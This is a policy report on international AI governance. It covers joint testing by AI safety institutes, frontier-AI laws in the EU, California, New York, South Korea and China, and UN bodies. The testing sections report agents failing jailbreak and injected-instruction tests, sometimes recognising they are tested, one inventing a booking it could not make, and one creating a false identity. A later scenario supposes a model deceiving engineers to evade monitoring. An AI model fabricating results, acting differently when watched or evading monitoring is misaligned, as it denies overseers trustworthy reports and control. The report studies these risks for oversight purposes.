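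In December 2025, members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes met in San Diego and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributed the new name to the group's evolving priorities and the pace of AI development, and announced that Britain would coordinate the network. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025) highlighted the removal of "safety" in its headline. The British and American institutes had already dropped the word from their own names.

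The name probably changed more than the laboratory work did, because the early joint tests were already mostly about method. But the new name reflects a narrower purpose. In 2024 the members set out to agree on how to assess risk. By February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* listed as an open question whether evaluations should use "risk models" at all. A risk model is a theory of how the thing being measured could lead to real harm. Participants pointed out that some useful tests don't need one. But a threshold does, because without some account of the harm, a government can't tell whether a model's score of 60% is too high.

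The network's membership has not changed since its founding, and China has never been a member. No Chinese institute took part in the joint tests below, although two of them included Mandarin. Testers outside China can download a Chinese model once its developer publishes the weights, but the network gives them no access to it before release. Even a perfect common test among the ten members would leave out the government that oversees some of the most capable developers.

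### Four attempts to get the same answer

For the pilot exercise, in October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, a model whose weights Meta had published. One test was a set of school maths problems. The institutes knew that good models had nearly mastered these problems, and chose them to find out whether all three institutes would get the same score. Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) reports that the scores differed, with the American institute getting 96.4%, the British 94.8% and the Singaporean 89.9%.

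The teams shared their code and read the model's answers together. The gap came from how the software extracted the final answer from the model's text, and from limits on how much reasoning the model could write out. Once they aligned these settings, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

A second test asked questions about short passages, some of which didn't contain the answer. The model scored 82.7 in the American run, 77.5 in the Singaporean and 73.3 in the British. There was no bug this time, but the Americans had spent longer refining their instructions and told the model to reason step by step, while the other two used basic instructions. A third test, which only the Americans ran, covered fourteen languages, and the model did best in English.

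*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the second exercise, which included nine of the ten members, all but the United States. Singapore tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 in ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. Japan and Australia also ran their own tests in Japanese and Mandarin. On average, human reviewers found 85.1% of one model's responses acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Protections were weakest against jailbreaks, especially outside English.

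The researchers also had a third AI model judge the responses, because people can't read everything a large test produces. It disagreed with the human reviewers on 18.9% of responses in Japanese and 15.0% in Telugu. In one case, a user had a lock of a named man's hair and asked whether it could be used for a DNA test. The model being tested explained what the test required and suggested getting legal advice. The AI judge accepted the answer because it contained a warning, while the human reviewer rejected it because it helped the user.

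Differences in local law also complicated the testing. The Canadian team reviewed the Cantonese responses and found that a prompt about copying T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* was not a useful test, because the poem's copyright had expired in Canada in 2016.

The third exercise moved on to agents, AI systems that use tools to carry out tasks. The same nine members took part and published the results at a meeting in Vancouver in July 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). In the first half, Singapore gave two agents 156 tasks involving fraud or sensitive information in each of nine languages, adding Hindi and dropping Cantonese and Malay. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* that the agents behaved safely in only about 46% and 23% of tasks on average.

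Those figures are rough, since each agent did each task only once and the judges often disagreed. One AI judge differed from the human judges on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. Some agents began a malicious task and then paused to ask a question. The human judges counted this as a failure because the agent had partly complied, but some AI judges passed it because the agent hadn't finished.

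An agent can also seem safe because it is incompetent. Some attacks hid malicious instructions in the material that an agent read, and these worked less well in Farsi than in English. The Canadian team suspected that the agents weren't good enough at following instructions in Farsi, and expected them to become less safe as they improved.

In the second half, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office gave two other models hacking puzzles. With one standard set of instructions, the better model succeeded in about 67% of its attempts on one collection of puzzles and 10% on the other. The choice of collection mattered more than any other variable the researchers examined. Some settings affected only one model. More randomness in the output, for instance, lowered one model's success rate but made little difference to the other's.

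Faults in the tests also lowered the scores. A keyword search found signs of problems with the test computers in 40% of one model's failed attempts and 13% of the other's. One puzzle gave the wrong name for a file, which directly caused four of ten attempts to fail. In a test for dangerous abilities, such mistakes make a model look safer than it is.

The most useful comparison came from two members, Singapore and South Korea, working on their own. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) describes how they wrote twelve realistic office tasks, such as welcoming new employees without revealing their predecessors' passwords. Both institutes tested the same three models with the same marking criteria and AI judge, but each built its own software for running the agents, and their scores differed.

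### One model on both sides of a threshold

Suppose a government allows companies to sell an office agent only if it completes at least half of its test runs with every step correct and no sensitive data mishandled. Baek and colleagues report that the Singaporean and Korean institutes each ran "Model B" 60 times on Singapore's six tasks. The model succeeded in 35 runs at the Singaporean institute and 21 at the Korean one. It could therefore be sold if the government relied on the Singaporean institute's results, but not if the government relied on the Korean institute's.

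The table adds two more invented rules. The third uses Llama's reading score as a stand-in for a dangerous ability, so a high score is worse than a low one.

| Invented rule | First laboratory | Second laboratory | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 50% of runs fully correct and safe | Singapore: 58.3% | South Korea: 35.0% | One allows the sale, the other forbids it |
| At least 95% of runs fully safe | Singapore: 100% | South Korea: 98.3% | Both allow the sale |
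| A score of 80 or more triggers extra safeguards | United States: 82.7 | United Kingdom: 73.3 | Only the American test triggers them |

With 60 runs on each side, chance is unlikely to explain a gap of 23 percentage points. The institutes set different limits on run length and simulated the user differently, but Baek and colleagues don't establish which difference was responsible. The two laboratories agree under the second rule because the gap was almost entirely in whether the agent did the job correctly. Safety results alone can be misleading, though, because an agent can avoid leaks by making too little progress on the task. In 5.5% of the Korean safety checks on Model B, the agent never got far enough to risk a leak.

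The third rule is closest to the thresholds in companies' safety frameworks. A developer could stay below 80 without falsifying anything by testing the model only with simple instructions. If two laboratories both did this, their results would agree, but both would underestimate the model's abilities. A common threshold therefore has to specify how hard the testers try, as well as the tasks and the pass mark. The network's members agree that evaluators should decide whether they are measuring a model's best performance or its performance in ordinary use. For weapons or cyberattacks, evaluators should measure its best performance, since a determined attacker will also spend time on the instructions.

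### Is evaluation keeping pace?

Testing methods seem to have improved in some respects. For the Singapore–Korea test, the institutes replaced broad questions about safety with narrow factual ones, such as whether an email contained a password. The AI judge agreed with human reviewers on 99.3% of the criteria the reviewers checked from Singapore's runs and 95.6% of those from Korea's. These scores aren't directly comparable with those from the 2025 exercise.

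Evaluation still lags behind the models. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the network completed its first guidance on best practice only in 2026, at its meeting in Seoul. The guidance tells outside evaluators how to choose tests, draw out a model's abilities and keep records. Further guidance, particularly on agents, is still to come, although businesses already give agents access to email and databases. The members also haven't settled how to test a whole AI system, with its tools and connections, rather than the model alone.

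A more awkward problem is that agents sometimes notice they are being tested. In 2025, one agent created a false identity on request while describing the task as a simulation. Singapore and South Korea worked hard to make their tasks realistic, and agents rarely showed explicit signs of recognizing a test. But when a flight-booking site wouldn't open, one agent decided it was in a demonstration and invented the reservation. Testers can't assume that an agent that behaves well when it thinks it is being tested will behave the same way in real use.

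### What the institutes can hold anyone to

The five questions have different answers for the American testing agreements and for the network.

| Question | American testing agreements | The institutes' network |
|---|---|---|
| Whom does it bind? | Five American developers, through negotiated agreements | Ten members, none of them legally |
| What must they do? | Let CAISI test models; supplying versions with fewer safeguards is optional | Exchange methods, and join exercises if they wish |
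| Who can check? | CAISI, on the models it receives | Members can repeat a test if they can get the model |
| What follows a breach? | Bad relations with the government; CAISI can't stop a release | Nothing |
| How easily can a party withdraw? | Fairly easily; the first two agreements have already changed | Very easily; a member can simply stop taking part |

The network's defenders can point out that it has lasted. In November 2024 Hersey reported concern about the American institute's future. Two years later that institute is still running and has agreements with five companies, up from two, and all ten members remain in the network. Governments that disagree about regulation can still agree on testing methods, for example that a token limit shouldn't change a maths score. The Paris Declaration of November 2026 names the network as a way to make evaluation results more comparable.

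However, the network has lasted with fairly weak commitments, which make it easy for governments to stay. The United States did not take part in the second and third exercises, although its institute had written some of the hacking-test software that the others used. In February 2026, NIST (2026) said that CAISI would continue to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network's discussions. None of the four joint exercises required a company to hand over an unreleased model.

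Critics are also right that neither the British nor the American institute can compel access or stop a release. OpenAI itself decided to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026. If an institute had found the same faults and OpenAI had wanted to launch anyway, the institute could only have warned the company and the government. Pre-release testing still counts as an intermediate outcome when a developer fixes a problem that the testers find. The network's joint exercises hardly qualify on their own, because they have changed governments' testing methods far more than companies' behavior.

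But legal powers wouldn't remove the need for this work. If a regulator barred Model B because of the Korean result, the company's lawyers would soon cite the Singapore result to challenge the ban.

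## How much can national and regional laws do without a treaty?

A legislature can give a regulator powers that most safety institutes lack, such as the power to demand documents, test a model without the developer's consent and impose fines. Several governments have passed binding rules for developers of advanced AI without waiting for a treaty. As of December 2026, the European Union, California, South Korea and China have such rules in effect, and New York's take effect on 1 January 2027.

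Few of the rules are red lines, though. Some forbid particular conduct by anyone. Many more require a company to write, publish and follow a safety framework. This makes promises like those companies made in Seoul enforceable in court, but each company still decides what to promise.

### What Europe forbids outright

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) contains probably the clearest legal red lines on AI now in force. Since February 2025, Article 5 has banned selling or using AI in the EU for certain practices. One is social scoring, which it defines as rating people on their behaviour or character and then treating them badly in unrelated settings or out of proportion to what they did. Others include harmful manipulation, predicting from a person's profile alone that they will commit a crime, scraping faces from the internet to build recognition databases, and inferring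 emotions at work or school. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Some of the Act's bans have exceptions. Police may not use live facial recognition in public places, except to find missing people, prevent an imminent attack or locate suspects in serious crimes. Since these exceptions are based on weighing benefits against harms, this ban isn't quite a red line in the campaigners' sense.

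The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the digital omnibus, added two more bans in July 2026, one on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material and one on those that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A company breaks the law if it sells a system intended to make this material, or if the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible" result and the system lacks adequate safeguards. A user breaks the law only by setting out to make the material.

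The drafting avoids a problem of proof found in other behavioural red lines, because a developer doesn't have to show that its system will never produce a forbidden image. According to the regulation's preamble, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent that outcome or sufficiently reduce its likelihood, even when users try to get round them. Developers may still build systems with a general ability to generate images, and testers may try to make a system produce abuse material to check that it complies. A ban on systems that help people make pathogens could use much the same wording.

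The prohibitions in Article 5 of the EU AI Act don't mention biological weapons, cyberattacks or self-replication, and they include none of the five red lines that scientists proposed in Beijing.

### Europe's duties for the most powerful models

The AI Act deals with those dangers through separate duties for "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". The European Commission describes systemic risks as risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models, or from others with an equivalent impact. A model is presumed to be in this class if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, though the developer can contest this and the Commission can add models below that threshold. Under *Chapter V*, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold or of learning that it will.

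The main duties are in Article 55. The developer must evaluate the model, including by having testers attack it, and must assess and mitigate systemic risks. It must also report serious incidents "without undue delay" and protect the model against theft. The duty to mitigate goes further than a duty to publish and follow a framework, because the Commission can find that a company left too much risk even though it fully followed its own framework.

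The Act is vague about what counts as good mitigation, so the Commission had independent experts draft a code of practice, which DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union* dates to 10 July 2025. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter agree to assess four risks in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They define levels of risk, decide in advance which are acceptable, and continue developing or selling a model only if its risks are acceptable. They usually have to bring in independent evaluators, and they must give the Commission's AI Office a report on each model by the time they release it.

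Each signatory still chooses its own levels, much as under the Seoul commitments, but a regulator receives its reasoning and can reject it.

The code also turns "without undue delay" into specific deadlines for a first report. A company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of a model's weights, ten days for a death, and fifteen days for other serious harm.

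Signing is voluntary. Most of the leading American developers signed in 2025, but xAI signed only the safety chapter and Meta refused. A company that doesn't sign still has the duties in Article 55 and must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance", which could well be more work than signing.

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to enforce these rules. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and require a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Under Article 101, the Commission can fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers are four months old, so there is little evidence yet of how the Commission will use them against a large American company.

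The omnibus strengthened the AI Office in some ways. It gave the Office sole charge of AI systems built by the same corporate group as their underlying model, which covers most well-known chatbots, and set out its powers to inspect premises and impose recurring penalties. Its preamble also tells the Commission to hire enough permanent technical staff.

But the omnibus also removed the Commission's power to approve a code of practice and give it "general validity", which could have extended the code to developers that had refused to sign. The Commission now only publishes an assessment of whether the code is adequate. It can still impose common rules if it finds the code inadequate, so Meta may still face such rules despite refusing to sign. The omnibus also gave businesses more time to meet the separate rules on high-risk uses, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending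 the AI Act* explains.

### California and New York

The two American state laws are much closer to the publish-and-follow model. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, has applied since January 2026. The law defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning, which is ten times the European threshold. Most of the duties fall on "large frontier developers", meaning frontier developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

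Such a company must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company sets thresholds for catastrophic risk, applies safeguards, uses outside assessors and manages the risks of models it runs internally. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or evading control.

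That definition gives California a common description of catastrophe, which the Seoul commitments lacked. But each company still sets its own threshold, and the law requires no particular test result, safeguard or decision to stop.

Its enforcement mostly concerns honesty and consistency. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation if a large developer breaks its own framework, misleads the public about catastrophic risk or fails to report an incident. A large developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. If the law had applied in 2025, xAI could still have deleted the thresholds that Grok 4 had crossed, but it would have had to explain why, and a misleading explanation would have been illegal.

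SB 53 also protects employees who work on these risks if they report a serious danger or a violation to the authorities. This may be its most useful check, because the law gives the state no power to test models. In September 2026, California enacted two laws on auditors, described in Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). One sets criteria for independent verification organisations. The other creates a register of AI auditors by January 2029 and bars unregistered people from auditing compliance with state law after that. Both laws regulate who may audit, but neither requires frontier developers to have an audit.

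New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) copies much of California's law. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* uses the same computing and revenue thresholds and the same definition of catastrophic risk. But it gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and raises the maximum penalty to $3 million for repeat violations. It also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services, funded by the large developers. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that this office can write more rules, including on reporting and publication, so the law could become stricter without another legislative vote.

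Both states had considered a rule closer to a red line. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill and then convened the working group whose principles SB 53 follows. New York's legislature passed a similar ban in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill only after lawmakers agreed to amend it, and the final version she signed in March 2026 contains no such ban. It also lacks the third-party audits and whistleblower protections of earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*.

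Legislators in two of the largest American states voted for a ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models, but both states ended up with a duty to publish instead. Although "unreasonable risk" is a hard standard to apply to a model nobody has released yet, courts apply similar standards to cars and medicines, and the European Parliament and the EU's member states accepted words like "reasonable" and "adequate" for intimate images.

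### South Korea and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Its safety duties apply to AI systems that were trained with at least 10²⁶ operations and meet further conditions in a government decree. The developer must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to accidents, and submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The ministry can investigate and order corrections. The highest fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the ministry promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. A frontier developer would probably care more about the ministry's disapproval than about the fine.

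China regulates AI services through several binding measures. The most important, the Interim Measures for generative AI of August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, regardless of the computing power behind them. Providers whose services could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China, usually before launch. Officials can order a provider to correct problems or suspend its service. In practice this is a form of licensing that gives the Chinese government more control over releases than any Western regulator has.

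However, the measures largely control content. They forbid material that endangers national security or undermines the political system, along with discrimination and false information, and they have no threshold for dangerous capabilities. Chinese authorities have discussed loss of control and weapons risks in a national AI safety framework, but the framework is not legally binding.

| Law | Who has to comply | Main safety duty | Deadline for reporting incidents | Maximum penalty | Regulator |
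|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk rules | Developers of models presumed risky above 10²⁵ operations | Assess and mitigate risks | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code | 3% of turnover or €15 million | AI Office |
| California, SB 53 | Developers above 10²⁶ operations; most duties also need revenue over $500 million | Publish and follow own framework | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation | Office of Emergency Services and attorney general |
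| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | As in California, with a link to New York | Publish and follow own framework | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million, then $3 million | Department of Financial Services and attorney general |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Developers of systems above 10²⁶ operations that meet other conditions | Assess and reduce risks, and submit the results | No fixed number of days in the Act | 30 million won | Ministry of Science and ICT |
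| China, Interim Measures | Providers of generative AI services to the public | Security assessment and filing; content controls | Promptly, for illegal content | Suspension of service, plus penalties in other laws | Cyberspace Administration |

### A developer's model crosses its own threshold

Suppose a Californian company with $10 billion in yearly revenue sells its models in all of these places and has signed the EU's code. On Monday 1 March 2027, its testers find that a new, unreleased model, trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, has crossed the company's own threshold for help with biological weapons.

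No law in the table requires the company to tell anyone about the worrying test result that day. The result is not a "critical safety incident" in California or New York, because those laws count only certain events, most of which involve death or injury. It is also not a "serious incident" in the EU, where harm must already have happened. The Commission knows that the model exists, because the company had to notify it when the training run was on course to exceed 10²⁵ operations, but that notice concerned computing power rather than what the model can do.

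In California and New York, what the company must do next depends mainly on its own framework. If it committed there to particular safeguards before release, both states require it to apply them. If it wrote only that it "may consider" them, releasing the model without them breaks neither state's law. In the EU, the company must reduce the risk to an acceptable level however its framework is worded, and by release day it must send the AI Office a report justifying its decision.

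If the company assesses the risks of using the model internally, it must send a summary to California's Office of Emergency Services and to the New York office, normally every three months. Officials in the two states might therefore learn of the result earlier, by the end of May. Both states must keep these summaries confidential, and the public would first see a summary of the assessment on release day, possibly with redactions. South Korea requires the company to assess and reduce the risk and submit the results. China requires a security assessment before a public launch there, but that assessment doesn't cover the company's own threshold.

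The company could also decide that its threshold was too low. If it raised the threshold on 2 March, California and New York would each give it 30 days, until 1 April, to publish the change and its reasons. The EU's code would require it to send the new version to the AI Office within five working days. Only the AI Office could then say that the new threshold was too high.

Suppose instead that on 1 March engineers discover the model deceiving them to evade monitoring, outside any test, in a way that clearly makes a catastrophe more likely, though nobody has been hurt. This is a critical safety incident in both states. The developer must report it to New York by 4 March and to California by 16 March, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. Europe's code might not require a report unless the deception amounted to a serious cybersecurity breach.

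If thieves stole the model's weights, the AI Office would expect a report within five days, but neither state would require one unless the theft led to death or injury. That is a strange omission in laws about catastrophic risk, because a thief with the weights can remove the model's safeguards, and a report made after someone is hurt is of little use.

The penalties differ even more than the deadlines. If this company ignored its framework and released the model, California could seek up to $1 million for the violation, which is 0.01% of the company's revenue. The EU could fine it up to about $300 million. California can add up penalties for several violations, and it has shown that it will go to court. In November 2026, it sued OpenAI over a break-in by OpenAI's AI agents. Even so, $1 million is about an hour of revenue for this company, so a fine of that size won't stop a release worth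 billions.

### The fight over federal pre-emption

The state laws have a more basic weakness, which is that Congress can override them. Federal law takes priority over state law in the United States, and SB 53 itself provides that it doesn't apply where federal law pre-empts it. (California has already done the same to its own cities and counties, which may not pass rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.)

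Congress has so far failed to use this power. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year freeze on state AI regulation from a budget bill. President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws in December 2025, and Hochul signed the first version of the RAISE Act days later (National Law Review). The order directs federal officials to challenge state laws in court and to pressure states through funding. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group that has contested every federal move of this kind since the order, argues that no president or agency can erase state AI laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026). This looks right for presidents acting alone, but an agency can sometimes pre-empt state law, though only with powers that Congress has given it.

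The most serious attempt in Congress is a draft that Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released on 4 June 2026. The 269-page Great American AI Act would suspend state laws on AI development for three years and require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026). It would also write some existing federal programmes into law (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026). House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and labour unions and consumer advocates also objected. A safety group said that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

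People who want red lines shouldn't necessarily oppose this kind of bargain. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires an audit, so a federal law that requires competent auditors to audit developers twice a year could be stronger than both. It would also cover developers with no link to New York or California. The worse outcome would be a federal law that suspends the state rules and puts little in their place, or one whose audits never start for lack of money.

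Industry is also divided over state laws. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed California's auditing laws because they could fragment regulation while national and international standards were still developing. OpenAI supported the laws and called on Congress to adopt mandatory national requirements based on models' capabilities. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026), Smith expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the Democrats' gains in the November midterm elections, but sees a chance of a federal standard, tougher oversight and closer ties with Europe.

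### Does a large market's law set standards abroad?

A government that can't persuade others to sign a treaty may still influence them through its market. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this the "Brussels effect". Companies that want European customers follow European rules, and often find it cheaper to follow them everywhere than to make two versions of a product. Other governments may then copy the rules because their own companies already comply.

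The AI Act seems designed for this. The law firm Cooley says it applies to companies anywhere in the world that put AI on the EU market. Frontier models also suit the theory fairly well, since a developer trains a model once and sells it around the world. If the AI Office's questions lead a company to test for weapons risks before training ends, customers in Brazil and India get the better-tested model too. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework is one product of such laws. American companies that signed the code in 2025 also accepted deadlines and reporting duties that no American law imposed at the time.

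Legislatures also seem to copy one another. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* describes how New York replaced its own definition of a large developer with California's revenue test. South Korea set its computing threshold at 10²⁶ operations, the figure in California's law. Legislatures can arrive at a shared definition this way without a treaty, and a company can prepare one framework for all three places.

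But New York became more like California partly by dropping stricter rules. When a large market goes first with a modest law, companies can point to it as the reasonable standard, and other legislatures find it harder to ask for more. Korea, California and New York also all set their compute thresholds ten times higher than the EU's, so the European figure for the most basic number in these laws hasn't spread.

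Companies can also keep a product out of Europe. In 2024 Meta chose not to release Llama models that could process images in the EU, citing unpredictable regulation. If a company can switch off a feature by location, such as an image filter, it needn't change that feature anywhere else. A European ban on nudification apps therefore does much less for people in other regions than a European requirement to test models before release.

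The EU's commitment has been less firm than the theory assumes. Its omnibus delayed parts of its AI law before they applied, after businesses complained about cost and the technical standards came late. Other governments considering a similar law will have noticed the delay. China has developed its own system based on content and registration, and there is little sign that European rules on systemic risk have changed it.

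This evidence suggests that large markets can spread procedures. They have spread frameworks, risk reports, incident reports and definitions of who counts as a frontier developer. They haven't yet spread a prohibition on any dangerous capability, but no large market has adopted one.

### Where the laws stop

The EU's AI Act is weakest for models that a company uses only internally. Its rules apply when a developer places a model on the market. The Act's preamble excludes models used purely for internal processes, provided those processes aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. Once a company plans to sell a model, the duties also cover its development. But a developer could use a powerful model internally for a year to write code and design the next model, and argue that the Act doesn't apply. Such use raises concerns about recursive self-improvement.

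California and New York do better here. Their laws require companies' frameworks to cover internal use, including the risk that a model evades oversight, and officials receive regular summaries of companies' assessments. But the states can't inspect the model, and a company must carry out an assessment only if its framework promised one, so it may have nothing to summarise.

National and regional laws are also hard to enforce against developers abroad. The EU requires most foreign developers to appoint a representative in Europe, and the Act's definition of a provider includes those who give their models away. Suppose a developer with no European staff, assets or customers publishes a model's weights for free. The Commission can fine the developer and order it to withdraw the model, but it may never collect the money, and thousands of people will still have copies. New York's law covers models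 "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state, which can include foreign models, but it faces the same enforcement problem.

Many developers also fall below the thresholds. A company with $400 million in revenue is exempt from most of SB 53 however dangerous its model, and one that trains with fewer than 10²⁶ operations is exempt from all of the law's frontier rules. In the bill's findings, California's legislators acknowledged that smaller developers may pose catastrophic risks in the future and that the state may then need more legislation. From January 2027, a state department must recommend each year whether to update the definitions. This review is sensible, but computing power is only a rough measure of danger, and it becomes less accurate as training gets more efficient.

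Military use is almost entirely outside these laws. The AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and South Korea's law has a similar exemption. SB 53 and the RAISE Act exclude risks from the lawful activity of the federal government, and SB 53 also doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. China's measures apply only to services for the public. A ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons, one of the most widely supported red lines, can't come from any of these laws, so the states that own the weapons would have to bind themselves.

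### The proposed ban on superintelligence

The strictest proposal before any of these legislatures is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. The bill, which has not become law, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI, and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. Unlike SB 53, it would forbid conduct regardless of what a company's own framework says.

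The most immediate objection is that the bill's ban on precursor traits would make existing systems illegal, as the libertarian magazine Reason argued in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). If legislators ban only superintelligence itself, however, officials may not recognise it until a company has built it. Banning the abilities that could lead to it requires drawing a line among abilities that today's models partly have and that millions of people use for ordinary work. A narrow list of traits, with a published test for each, would be easier to defend than a broad one.

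Another objection is that an American ban would restrain American companies and leave everyone else free to continue. This is a serious problem for a permanent ban, but less so for a short pause. A federal law would still cover more frontier AI development than any other country's law could. It might also make an agreement with China easier to negotiate, because the United States would be asking China to accept a restriction it had already accepted itself. But China might instead catch up. Nobody can know in advance which would happen, and few members of Congress seem willing to take the risk.

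A pause would also delay useful products and could interrupt safety research that needs the newest models. Supporters can answer that a red line is supposed to hold despite such drawbacks, but they would have to show that the danger is grave enough. Casar now seems to favour a narrower aim, and in November called a ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress. Such a ban would still have to define recursive self-improvement, since developers already use AI to write much of their code, but inspectors could at least look for it inside a company.

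### The five questions

1. Whom do the laws bind? Companies, and in the case of Article 5 also public bodies and other users. The duties for frontier models reach developers that cross a computing or revenue trigger and have some link to the market. No government has accepted a limit on its own military.

2. What must they do? Article 5 tells them what not to do, but its list stops short of weapons and loss of control. For those risks, the EU and South Korea require developers to reduce the danger, while California and New York require them to follow their own frameworks.

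3. Who can check? The AI Office has the strongest powers, since it can test a model itself. Officials in California and New York depend on companies' reports, and California also has protected whistleblowers. China's regulator assesses services before launch, mostly for content.

4. What follows a breach? In the EU, a fine large enough to matter and possibly an order to withdraw the model. In California and New York, a lawsuit for an amount that a large developer would barely notice, plus bad publicity. China can suspend a service.

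5. How easily can a government drop them? Less easily than a declaration, but more easily than the word "law" suggests. The European Parliament passed the omnibus by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its summary, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), and the whole process took about eight months from proposal to publication. New York replaced the entire RAISE Act before it took effect. One vote in each chamber of Congress and a president's signature could suspend the Californian and New York laws together. All of this would at least happen in public, and a company couldn't do it alone by posting a new version of its policy.

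## What can the UN Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue deliver?

No national law on frontier AI reaches every foreign developer, and nearly all such laws leave out the military. The United Nations could in principle fill these gaps, because its 193 member states include the United States and China. In August 2025 its General Assembly created the Scientific Panel, which assesses evidence on AI, and the Global Dialogue, where governments and others meet once a year to discuss it. Neither body can make rules, so the question is whether they help governments write them.

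### What the two bodies may do

The founding text, resolution 79/325, is the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). It gives the Panel forty members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General recommends forty names after an open call, and the Assembly appoints them. Members need expertise in AI or a related field, and the list must balance regions and genders. No more than two members may share a nationality or affiliation, UN employees can't serve, and candidates must disclose conflicts of interest. In his *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*, António Guterres said three UN bodies had reviewed more than 2,600 candidates.

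The Panel publishes one report a year, plus briefs on particular topics when it chooses. These must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The Panel may write that outsiders can't check a company's thresholds, and describe how aviation regulators deal with a similar problem, but it cannot tell governments to adopt a threshold. Campaigners therefore can't say that the UN's scientists have asked for a red line, though a sympathetic description of one workable option can read a lot like a recommendation.

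The resolution also confines both bodies to "the non-military domain". A draft that the UN (2025) circulated in June applied this limit only to the resolution itself, but the final version extends it to everything the Panel and the Dialogue do. The Panel therefore can't assess AI in nuclear command. It also can't assess autonomous weapons, which several campaigners put at the top of their lists.

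The Dialogue meets for up to two days a year alongside another UN event. Governments, companies, academics and campaigners take part. Two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, then write a summary, which governments don't negotiate or sign. But the co-chairs of the second Dialogue, in 2027, must also consult governments to agree on "common understandings on priority areas" for international AI governance. The resolution doesn't call for governments to agree on anything else about how to govern AI.

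### From no vote to 117–2

The General Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote on 26 August 2025, although the United States could have requested one. According to the UN's press service, the United States requested a vote at the same meeting on a text about cooperation with a group of former Soviet republics, and cast the only vote against it.
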